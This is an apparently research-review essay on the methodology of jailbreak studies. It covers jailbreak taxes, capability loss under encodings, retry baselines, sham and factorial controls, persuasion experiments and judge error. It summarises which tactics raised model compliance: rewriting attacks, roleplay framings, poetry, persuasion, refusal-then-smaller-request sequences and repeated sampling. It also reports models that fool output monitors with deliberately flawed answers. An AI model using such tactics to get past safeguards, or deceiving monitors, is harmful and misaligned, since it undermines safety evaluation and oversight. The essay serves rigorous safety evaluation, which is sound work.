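A model that bluffs is a problem for a crossed design. If it can't read an encoded request, it may confidently answer a different one, and a lenient judge would count that as surviving ability. A fine-tuned model that has become worse at everything causes the opposite problem, because it may fail at encodings the original could read. Bluffing seems fixable, since it fell substantially after 50 more training steps that rewarded the bluffing model for admitting what it couldn't do.

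A model may refuse even harmless questions because of the transformation, as Zhang and colleagues found with encoded prompts. Swapping letters for lookalikes raised refusals of harmless requests from 1–16% in plain text to 30–99% across four models, although all four could decode most of this text when asked to. A researcher who counted only correct answers would mistake the 99% refusal rate for a nearly total loss of ability.

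How often a model refuses harmless encoded requests depends on the encoding and the model. With a second encoding, the three models that could read it refused 6%, 9% and 41% of harmless requests. The fourth model refused every request, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't read the text, so researchers need a comprehension check to interpret even the refusals.

Role and story framing can also trigger refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its responses to harmless requests framed like jailbreaks. If a model that normally gets 80% of questions right refused that share at random, its score would drop to 66% without any loss of ability. GPT-4o may well have refused far less often, especially since general-knowledge questions are rarely sensitive. Counting refusals, wrong answers and unreadable answers separately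 would show how often it refused, and takes little extra work.

Refusals can also be disguised as failures. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it useless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study, though classifiers trained on the models' activations could detect them reliably. A judge that noticed the errors might attribute them to lost ability.

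The crossed design helps distinguish lost ability from refusal if the researcher pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that needs similar knowledge and applies the same transformation to both. If the model answers the harmless requests correctly but gets the harmful ones wrong, the transformation probably did not remove its ability. This test requires questions whose answers the researcher can check.

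### A tax on jailbroken answers

It takes an expert to judge whether a weapon design would work, but anyone can check the answer to a school mathematics problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, broke the refusals with jailbreaks, and counted the correct answers. They used three methods to produce the refusals:

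1. They told the model in its standing instructions not to answer questions on the topic. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems, while the 8B and 405B versions refused 69.5% and 78.3%.
2. They fine-tuned the 8B and 70B models on examples of refusals, which led both to refuse about 95% of the problems.
3. They reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs, drugs or other harmful subjects, so that a model's existing safety training would cause the refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these.

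They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak, including added text, translation and rewriting by another model, as well as a baseline that simply retrained the model to answer. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Normal accuracy is the original model's accuracy on the plain questions, while jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. One rewriting attack had a tax of 91% on these problems, so the model's accuracy must have fallen to about 8.5%, since $(93.9-8.5)/93.9 \approx 0.91$. The largest tax in the study was 92%, also in mathematics.

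Other jailbreaks, such as retraining the model or giving it many examples of forbidden questions with answers, largely preserved its accuracy. How often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly related to how good the answers were. This conflicts with the trend that Souly and colleagues reported. Nikolić and colleagues counted a response only if it contained an answer in the required format, so their result fits the suspicion that Souly and colleagues' phrase search created some of that trend.

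(One passage in *The Jailbreak Tax* defines a success as a *correct* answer. If that were so, every jailbroken model would have an accuracy of 100%, so the results must rest on the other definition it gives, any answer that isn't a refusal.)

Taxes on different tests aren't directly comparable. The biology questions had four options, so a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% right. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2%, so falling to guesswork would be a tax of only 68%. A guess at a mathematics problem is almost always wrong, so the tax there can exceed 90%.

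Nikolić and colleagues checked that making models refuse hadn't damaged their abilities. When instructions produced the refusals, adding a counter-instruction restored normal accuracy. Models that refused mathematics or biology did about as well as before on unrelated subjects. One model fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% for the original.

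Still, the tax uses only two cells of the crossed design. It compares the original model on plain questions with the refusing model on jailbroken ones, so both the model and the prompt change. A model trained to refuse mathematics might give careless or deliberately wrong answers when a jailbreak gets it to respond. A researcher could test this by giving the successful jailbreak prompts to the original model, which was not trained to refuse mathematics. If it also scored 8.5%, the prompts would be causing the low score. If it scored 90%, the refusal training would be affecting the answers even after the model had stopped refusing.

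### Did the question survive?

In the third method, a language model reworded the mathematics problems to make them harmful, which could easily have ruined some of them. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had each harmful version reworded again, this time about harmless but unusual things such as unicorns and potions. They kept a harmful problem only if the target model answered its harmless counterpart correctly. Most damage to a harmful problem would carry over to its counterpart, because the counterpart was made from it.

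The filter was necessary because Llama 3.1 405B normally solved 95.1% of the school problems but only 52.0% of the harmless rewordings. So the rewording either damaged many problems or made them much harder, and without a filter the drop in accuracy would have looked like an effect of the jailbreak.

It is an imperfect payload check, though, because the second rewording might repair an error in the first, just as a back-translation can. A single correct answer can also be lucky. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, the problem will usually pass the filter, but the model will still get it wrong in 30% of later attempts, with or without a jailbreak. Having the model answer each harmless version several times would deal with this.

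On the harmful problems that remained, jailbreaks reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by up to 26%, even though two rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. The study describes one error from an attack that added examples, on a problem that had been changed from a worker's cargo to drug trafficking. The model had correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in the harmless version. When jailbroken, it explained its reasoning in detail but misapplied some of the worker's raises and arrived at 7.

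The size of this loss depends on the baseline. Nikolić and colleagues list Claude's accuracy on the harmless rewordings as 56.5%, but accuracy should be close to 100% on problems chosen because Claude had answered them correctly. If 56.5% is the accuracy before filtering and they used it as the baseline, the 26% loss understates how much the jailbreaks reduced accuracy on the problems that passed the filter.

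The rewriting attack with the 91% tax raises the same question about the payload, because another model rewrites the whole prompt until the target responds, and the rewritten problem may have lost a number that the solution needs. Nikolić and colleagues also ran a "don't modify" version, which told the rewriting model to change only the context around the question. If the two versions otherwise behave alike, any difference between their taxes estimates how much of the loss comes from altered questions, and the loss that remains in the restricted version comes from the added context or the target's own failures.

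A second rewriting attack, which always included a similar instruction not to modify the question, suggests that altered questions can't explain all of the lost accuracy. It still reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%, while the unrestricted attack reduced it by more than 80%. The attacks differ in more than the instruction, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the instruction's effect. A model may also modify a question despite being told not to. An easy first check would be to compare the numbers in each rewritten problem with those in the original, and a person could then read the problems where they differ.

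These results also complicate the ranking by Souly and colleagues, who singled out the same unrestricted attack as one of the few effective ones. Its answers had some of their highest scores for being specific and convincing. Perhaps rewriting damages a request for advice less than a mathematics problem, in which one changed number makes the answer wrong. Or perhaps the scoring model gave high scores to answers that read well but wouldn't have worked. Mathematics problems test ability precisely, but the taxes measured on them may poorly estimate what an attacker loses on other tasks.

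### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used the harmless-question version of the design on a larger scale. It applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on encodings, to the questions in five biology benchmarks and tested five Claude models. It also tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, in a mode that lets it reason at length before answering.

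The table gives accuracy on two of the benchmarks and the average over all five. GPQA Diamond has difficult graduate-level science questions, and WMDP Bio mostly tests recall of biological knowledge. Each jailbroken accuracy is the mean over all the jailbreaks.

| Model | GPQA: plain | GPQA: jailbroken | WMDP Bio: plain | WMDP Bio: jailbroken | Average relative loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
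| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

The 7.7% figure for Opus 4.6 therefore applies only with extended reasoning. Most of it comes from one DNA cloning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. The cloning accuracies are consistent with a test of just 33 questions, so one more wrong answer at baseline would have reduced both the baseline accuracy and the measured drop by three percentage points.

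GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Haiku's accuracy of 39.1% is closer to that than to its normal 64.6%. Haiku lost 64% of its accuracy above the guessing level, while Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost 8%. The gap between weak and strong models is even wider by this measure.

For every jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting an explanation first or telling the model to decode everything before answering, and kept the best result. This imitates an attacker who experiments. It would have been badly misleading if the plain questions had got only one attempt, but they got the same ten:

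$$\text{relative loss}=1-\frac{\max_{s}\,\text{accuracy}(\text{jailbreak},s)}{\max_{s}\,\text{accuracy}(\text{plain},s)}$$

Here $s$ is the way of asking. The choice of baseline matters. Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode got only 59.1% of plain GPQA questions right when it had to answer directly. Compared with that baseline, jailbreaks would appear to raise its accuracy by almost half, to 87.3%.

Weak and strong models did best with different instructions. Haiku most often did best when asked directly, while Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode most often did best when told to decode first. An instruction to decode can change whether a model refuses a harmful request, as in the reactivity problem. So the accuracy in this study describes what a model can do with the best instructions, which might not get past its refusals.

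### Reading the code or solving the problem

Much of the loss in weaker models seems to be a failure of comprehension. Zhu and colleagues went through GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with performance on the questions (r = 0.793). A linear relationship with decoding therefore accounts for about 63% of the variation in performance ($0.793^2$). Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Decoding and performance could still both partly reflect something else, such as the length of the encoded text.

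The more text a jailbreak added to a question, the more accuracy the models lost, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held for encodings and other jailbreaks separately. How unusual the text was, as measured by a language model, had no significant relation to the loss. A long encoding gives a model more chances to make an error and more material to keep track of.

The losses are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy over all questions and didn't separate refusals from wrong answers. Small models in other studies often refused harmless text in strange formats. If Haiku did this more than Opus, some of the difference between them would come from refusal. The correlation with decoding makes it unlikely that refusal explains most of the trend, but a refusal count for each model would have shown how much it contributes.

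Second, the jailbreak transformed the question but left the answer options in plain text. A model that couldn't decode the question might still pick the most likely option, particularly if it knew enough biology to rule out implausible ones. The test would then understate how much ability the model had lost. A researcher could measure this effect by sending the options alone or with an unrelated encoded question. An attacker who wants instructions also has no answer options to give the model, and needs far more than a single letter in reply.

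### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found similar jailbreak taxes in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and concluded that greater capability doesn't reduce the tax. The tax clearly falls as capability rises in Zhu and colleagues' results. I think both could be right about the models and attacks they tested.

The two studies differ most in their attacks. The newer study uses fixed templates, often combined with an encoding, and no language model rewrites the question. In most cases the whole question is still in the prompt, so a more capable model should be better at finding and answering it. But if a rewriting attack drops a number from a mathematics problem, no model can solve it. The two highest taxes in the older study came from rewriting attacks, which the newer study didn't include.

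The models hardly overlap in ability either. On WMDP Bio, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% in plain text, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The comparison is rough, because Haiku was tested with ten ways of asking and the studies may have used different subsets of the questions. The loss on this benchmark fell from 33% for Haiku to 14% for Sonnet 4, the next model up, so all three Llama models may have been below the level at which the tax starts to fall.

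Whether the trend appears may also depend on the metric. Suppose a weak model responds that it can't read half of its encoded questions, and answers the rest as well as usual. The older method leaves out the unanswered half and shows no tax, while the newer one shows a 50% loss. If a stronger model can read every question, only the newer method shows an improvement. Reporting both numbers would make the studies much easier to compare.

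The two studies also disagree about how task difficulty affects the loss. Nikolić and colleagues found no greater loss on harder mathematics, and their two rewriting attacks reduced performance most on the easiest problems. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which requires little. But difficulty isn't the same as the number of reasoning steps, and even school mathematics takes several steps. With only five benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues call their pattern suggestive.

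A more decisive test would run rewriting attacks and encodings on the same range of recent models, keep only prompts that pass a payload check, and report the losses both with and without unanswered questions. If the loss from rewritten prompts that passed the check shrank as models improved, that would settle most of the disagreement in favor of Zhu and colleagues.

### Tasks that take more than one answer

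Results for AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in several steps, conflict in a similar way. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 110 harmful tasks with a harmless version. In one harmful task, the agent must find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless version, it must find the official consular website and report a lost passport. Both require a search and an email, so the harmless version shows whether the agent has the skills when it has no reason to refuse.

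To see whether a jailbreak had harmed the agents' abilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues calculated a separate score for the tasks the agents hadn't refused. Most of the scoring used fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. They found that jailbroken agents kept their capabilities and could still carry out coherent harmful plans. But the tasks were fairly easy, and as Nikolić and colleagues point out, the finding is based on a single jailbreak method.

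Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses in a preliminary experiment on open-ended biology research than on single-question benchmarks. They used a variant of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing, which makes this the non-refusing version of the crossed design. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost between 8% and 15% on the single-question benchmarks.

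The agent was told to write in code throughout the encoded tasks, including in its notes and final answer, but it often slipped back into plain text. Its performance might have fallen further if it had fully complied. Zhu and colleagues say one of the unencoded jailbreaks also did badly because its added text interfered with the task instructions, and they think an attacker could adapt it to avoid this. The average is a rough estimate because each condition had only 30 tasks, and these were much harder than reading one encoded question and choosing a letter.

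## Would the same success have come without the transformation?

Even if a transformed request keeps its original meaning and the model understands it and answers it well, the transformation may have made no difference. The model might also have answered the plain request if the researchers had tried it as many times.

### Asking again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Suppose a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

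$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 40% for 50 and about 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published attack that left the harmful requests unchanged and sampled eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how the model samples words. A scoring model then selected the best of the 392 responses for the judge. The reported success rate was 89%, against 31% for a rival attack that got one response per request. These rates can't show which attack is better because the attacks had different numbers of attempts.

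Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20% under nearly every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

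The average success rate alone doesn't show how much retrying helps. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, but retrying adds nothing. Researchers have to run the plain requests repeatedly to find out.

Few studies have given plain requests as many attempts as jailbreaks. Chu and others compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request, to plain requests that got a single attempt. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the other jailbreaks less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request, the success rate on that model was 83%.

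The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The resampling also used a very random setting, which can produce incoherent text that a judge might wrongly count as a success. Still, retrying could account for most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at the default setting of a popular program for running open models. Llama 2 7B had answered none of their 50 plain requests on a single attempt. With 100 attempts per request, the share answered was 100% under the judge that looked for refusal phrases, 80% under the preference-trained classifier, and 50% under the stricter language model judge. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

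Under the strict judge, none of the eight attacks in the main experiment exceeded a 30% success rate on this model. Sending each plain request 100 times therefore beat all of them, though no attack got more than 25 responses per request.

As with payload checks, retrying also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. This probably helps explain the 100% figure, since some high-scoring responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

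It is still reasonable to count repeated attempts, because an attacker can retry. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably argue that a single refusal is weak evidence about a model's safety. But a study that tries the transformed request 50 times should also try the plain one 50 times, and preferably report how both success rates rise with the number of attempts.

The formula becomes less accurate when requests differ in difficulty. One of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks, a story framing, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. If every request had a 32% chance per response, the success rate with five responses would have been 85% ($1-0.68^5$). The observed rate was 66%, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

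The formula also doesn't describe attacks that use failed attempts to revise the prompt. In the same experiment, the researchers cut a rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, and its success rate fell from 64% to 16%. It went from leading the story framing by 32 points to trailing it by 50. The change reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

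### Four comparisons

A claim that a transformation caused the success needs more than one comparison, because several things change when a researcher transforms a prompt.

| Control condition | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The plain request, with the same settings and number of attempts | The model would have answered anyway |
| A sham transformation, matched in length and format | Any long or unusual prompt would have worked |
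| Each component of a compound transformation alone | One component does all the work |
| The same transformation on harmless requests | The surrounding text produces the harmful-looking response whatever the request |

Researchers need to rerun the plain requests even if they have already tested them, because many studies keep only requests that the model refused at first. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and happens to refuse it during screening. It will answer about half of the later attempts even without a transformation, an effect called regression to the mean.

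In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) calculated how many successes could have come without the transformation. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered each original request. Based on the original refusal rates, about 29 of the 265 would have been answered on all four new attempts even if the rewriting had changed nothing, but 263 were.

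Regression to the mean can't explain that result. The rewrites were designed to request something milder, which is the kind of change a payload check is meant to detect.

### What a sham has to match

A sham transformation, like a placebo in medicine, should look like the treatment but lack the ingredient that supposedly makes it work, so the researcher needs a theory of what that ingredient is. If a role framing is supposed to work by giving the model permission, the sham could be an equally long role that doesn't give permission. If an encoding is supposed to hide the harmful request, the sham could encode a harmless part of the prompt and leave the request readable. These are proposals, and a good sham will often be hard to write.

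In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues had a language model turn about 1,200 harmful requests into verse and sent both versions to Qwen3-14B, an open model. The requests succeeded 10.44% of the time as prose and 46.92% of the time as poetry. But the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so length could have caused some of the difference. Prose versions as long as the poems would have tested this.

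The researchers tried to find out which features of the poems mattered, using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing the rhyme from successful poems led the model to refuse 5 of 30. Adding rhyme to refused prose produced unsafe answers in 7 of 30, but on inspection, the cause was the milder synonyms that had replaced alarming words to make the lines rhyme, not the rhyme itself. Moving the harmful vocabulary from the prose into the poems also changed the outcomes, but swapping in moderately neutral words didn't.

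Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single poetic device explains the jailbreaks and that many small irregularities add up. That may be right, but the experiment lacks a sham edit, which would reword the same texts without touching any poetic device. All the poems had succeeded before the edit and all the prose had failed, so an edit could only make a poem fail or a prose prompt succeed. Editing a device changed about 16% of outcomes on average, and a sham edit might have changed nearly as many. The vocabulary result is more informative and suggests that the right control for a poem is prose with the same substituted words.

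Other research on language models uses matched controls of this kind. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares an instruction to provide academic citations with an instruction to be specific and detailed. A longer answer has room for more citations, so the comparison separates the effect of asking for citations from that of asking for more text. Response length matters in jailbreak studies too, because a longer response gives the judge more material that might look harmful.

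*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political requests, matched 108 pairs of prompts on length. Average word counts were identical, but a half-character difference in length was statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the pairs varied so little. The study sensibly used the size of the difference, rather than its significance, to assess the match.

A placebo can also keep researchers from reading too much into a small improvement. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models' judgments were 45.0% accurate with no explanation, 47.9% with a real explanation and 45.8% with a placebo text. None of the differences was significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the real explanations helped.

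### Separating components

Many jailbreaks combine several changes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher puts 100 harmful requests inside a role framing and adds a block of instructions at the end. Compliance rises from 5% to 40%, and the researcher credits the role. Testing all four combinations gives a different picture:

| | No added instructions | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|
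| No role | 5% | 30% |
| Role | 10% | 40% |

The instructions alone raise compliance by 25 points and the role alone by 5. Together they raise it by 35, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra amount is the interaction:

$$(40-30)-(10-5)=5$$

So the instructions account for most of the effect. It is unclear whether the role makes them more effective, because the estimate of that interaction combines the random error of four rates. If the four groups were independent, the estimate's 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

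Now suppose that the instructions alone had produced only 8%. The interaction would be $(40-8)-(10-5)=27$ points. Neither component would be effective by itself, so a researcher who tested each only in isolation would conclude that neither mattered. Every combination is therefore worth testing, though the number of combinations doubles with each added component, from four for two components to 32 for five.

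Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested all eight combinations of three components: a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions. They kept the request fixed, didn't change the wording or order of the parts they retained, and tested four versions of the framing on models from three families. The effect of one component depended on which others were present, and some that did little alone became influential in combination. So the question of whether the persona works may have no single answer.

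Each component also makes the prompt longer, and Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the effects only to whole segments of text. Replacing a missing component with neutral text of the same length would help separate the effects of its content from those of its length.

They also wrote a harmless counterpart for every request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. These counterparts test the model's ability, and they can also show whether the framing itself produces the harmful-looking text. A story about a criminal may lead a model to write menacing dialogue whatever the user asked for, and a lenient judge may count that as a successful jailbreak.

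*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used this comparison in a related experiment. It placed either harmful or safe example texts in a prompt, with or without an instruction to imitate them, and measured how often the model then gave misaligned answers to other questions. With harmful financial texts, the rate was 0% without the instruction and 66.4% with it. With harmful sports texts, the rates were 1.6% and 53.9%. Safe sports texts produced no misaligned answers with or without the instruction, so the instruction had an effect only when the texts were harmful.

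The safe texts in that comparison were about half as long as the harmful ones, so length was a possible confound until a later experiment corrected the difference. The result also doesn't show anything specific to misalignment, as the study acknowledges, because a model that simply follows instructions would match the harmfulness of whatever text it was asked to imitate.

### Persuasion with matched controls

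Psychologists who study persuasion have used matched controls in research on refusals. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion, including authority, praise and prior commitment, would get GPT-4o mini to comply with two objectionable requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug. For each request and principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control similar in length, tone and context, then ran each 1,000 times. Average compliance was 72.0% with the persuasive prompts and 33.3% with the controls.

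The control for prior commitment was the plain request with nothing around it. It succeeded 0.7% of the time for the drug, which makes it possible to see what would have happened if the researchers had compared every persuasive prompt with the plain request:

| Principle (drug request) | Control | Persuasion | Gain over control | Gain over plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.5 | 94.5 |
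| Commitment | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Liking (praise) | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 | 98.9 |
| Reciprocity | 85.4% | 92.3% | 6.9 | 91.6 |
| Scarcity | 47.9% | 77.0% | 29.1 | 76.3 |
| Social proof | 1.0% | 17.5% | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Unity | 29.6% | 54.2% | 24.6 | 53.5 |

Praising the model appears to add almost 99 points over the plain request, but it adds nothing over the matched control. Averaged over the seven principles, the apparent gain falls by about half when measured against the controls.

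The model already complied with the drug request 99.9% of the time under the control, so praise had almost no room to increase compliance. Praise did raise compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%, so the table doesn't show that it is useless. But something in the control's supposedly neutral text made the model comply with the drug request nearly every time, and the experiment can't identify what. Such a large effect from a sham is a reason to run more component tests.

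The effect was smaller elsewhere. In 70,000 more conversations with five new requests, persuasion raised compliance by 28 points instead of 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, it raised compliance from 23% to 33%, but those figures leave out 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of those, the control prompt already got 100% compliance, and in the other 10, neither version got any. Persuasion didn't raise compliance in any of the 22, so the average gain over all 49 was at most about 6 points ($10.4\times27/49$).

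A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with requests about six regulated substances. The researchers picked substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, which avoids most of the ceiling problem. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the prompts that used a persuasion principle, and it rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle.

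This is good evidence that persuasive wording can raise compliance, and the smaller effect seems more believable than the original 39 points. Compliance with the controls still ranged from 19% for praise to 57% for social proof. That range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, so neutral-looking context can matter more than the principle being tested.

Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, but it also had the weakest control. In the persuasive version, the model first answered an easier request, while the control had no earlier exchange. Perhaps any previous conversation about chemistry would have worked as well. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

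### When the control has an effect of its own

Jordan's experiment included the kind of control that the commitment test lacked. It concerned a technique in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. Jordan tested 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution on nine models, ten times in each of four conditions:

- The small request alone.
- The small request after the model refused a larger version of it.
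- The small request after a harmless factual question on the same topic.
- The small request after the model refused a large request on an unrelated topic.

As a manipulation check, judges confirmed that the models had declined the large request, which they had in 82% to 100% of the conversations.

The harmless question alone lowered compliance by 17.8 points on average, so the technique's measured effect depends on the control. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 0.3% after the harmless question, and 13.8% after refusing the larger request. The technique therefore lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with asking after the harmless question. On five of the nine models, switching controls would have reversed the conclusion.

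Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. An attacker deciding whether to use the technique needs to know how it compares with a direct request. A psychologist who wants to know whether the refused larger request does more than any other earlier exchange needs a comparison in which a harmless question takes its place.

On Claude Opus 5, compliance rose by 36.5 points, from 29.3% to 65.8%, when the model had first refused a larger request, and by 16.8 points when it had first refused an unrelated one. So nearly half of the gain seems to come from having refused anything at all. Jordan notes that there is still no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would show how much a change of subject matters.

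These were requests for opinions, and the gains did not carry over to requests from public benchmarks. The results don't show how an earlier exchange would affect a request for drug synthesis. If it also lowered compliance with that request, the missing control in Meincke and colleagues' study would have made commitment look weaker than it is.

### Pairing by request

Some requests nearly always get an answer and others almost never do. If a researcher transforms one set of requests and leaves a different set plain, a difference in difficulty between the sets can look like an effect of the transformation. Sending both versions of every request avoids this. The estimated effect is the average difference within requests:

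$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar p_i^{\,\tau}-\bar p_i^{\,I}\right)$$

Here $\bar p_i^{\,\tau}$ is the share of runs in which the transformed version of request $i$ succeeds, and $\bar p_i^{\,I}$ is the same share for the plain version. Jordan calculated the effects this way.

Repeated runs of one request are not independent observations of how the transformation affects harmful requests in general, because they all share whatever makes that request easy or hard. With $m$ runs of each version, the variance of the estimate is roughly

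$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is how much the true effect varies between requests and $\sigma_w^2$ is the random variation between runs of the same request. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 30 points across requests, and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.4:

| Requests | Runs of each version per request | Total runs of each version | Standard error |
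|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 9.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |

Running 500 requests once each gives a more precise estimate than running 50 requests 1,000 times each, with a hundredth as many runs. A researcher who treated the 50,000 runs as independent would report a standard error of about 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the correct value.

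A standard solution is to resample whole requests. The researcher draws requests at random from the test set, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each request together, and recalculates the effect. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which requests were in the set. Jordan used 10,000 resamples, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* resampled its questions in the same way.

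The 28,000 conversations in *Call Me A Jerk* came from only 28 prompts and two requests. A thousand runs of one prompt measure its compliance rate to within about 3 points, but they show little about other requests. This may be why the effect fell by a quarter when the researchers added five more requests.

The wording of the transformation raises the same problem. Even the 126,000 conversations in the follow-up used one pair of prompts per principle, adapted to each substance, and Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle. To support a claim about authority or role framing in general, a study needs to test several independently written versions of each and report the results for every version separately.

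## Does the success label mean the same thing under every transformation?

A study can have the right controls and still find a false effect, because the judge labeling the responses may make more mistakes on some kinds of response than on others. Transforming a prompt changes how the model responds. A model given an encoded request may reply with half-decoded fragments, and one told to play a role may stay in character while providing nothing useful. If the judge mistakes such replies for harmful help, the transformation will seem to work even if it gets no more harmful help from the model.

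### What judges measure

Liu and colleagues sort responses to jailbreaks into five categories. A rejective response refuses. An irrelevant one has nothing to do with the base request, an unhelpful one is on topic but too vague or fragmentary to use, and an incorrect one gives wrong or unworkable instructions. A successful response provides detailed, usable help. The three main kinds of judge tend to label these categories differently:

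| Response | Judge looks for refusal phrases | Judge looks for harmful content | Judge rates usefulness for the base request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejective | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Irrelevant | Success | Success if it is harmful in some other way | Failure |
| Unhelpful | Success | Often success | Failure or low score |
| Incorrect | Success | Usually success | Often success, unless the judge checks facts |
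| Successful | Success | Usually success | Success |

Searching for refusal phrases at least takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. Judges of harmful content can err in both directions. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 6% of the responses to any attack, while human raters found success rates of up to 22.5%.

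### StrongREJECT and its later tests

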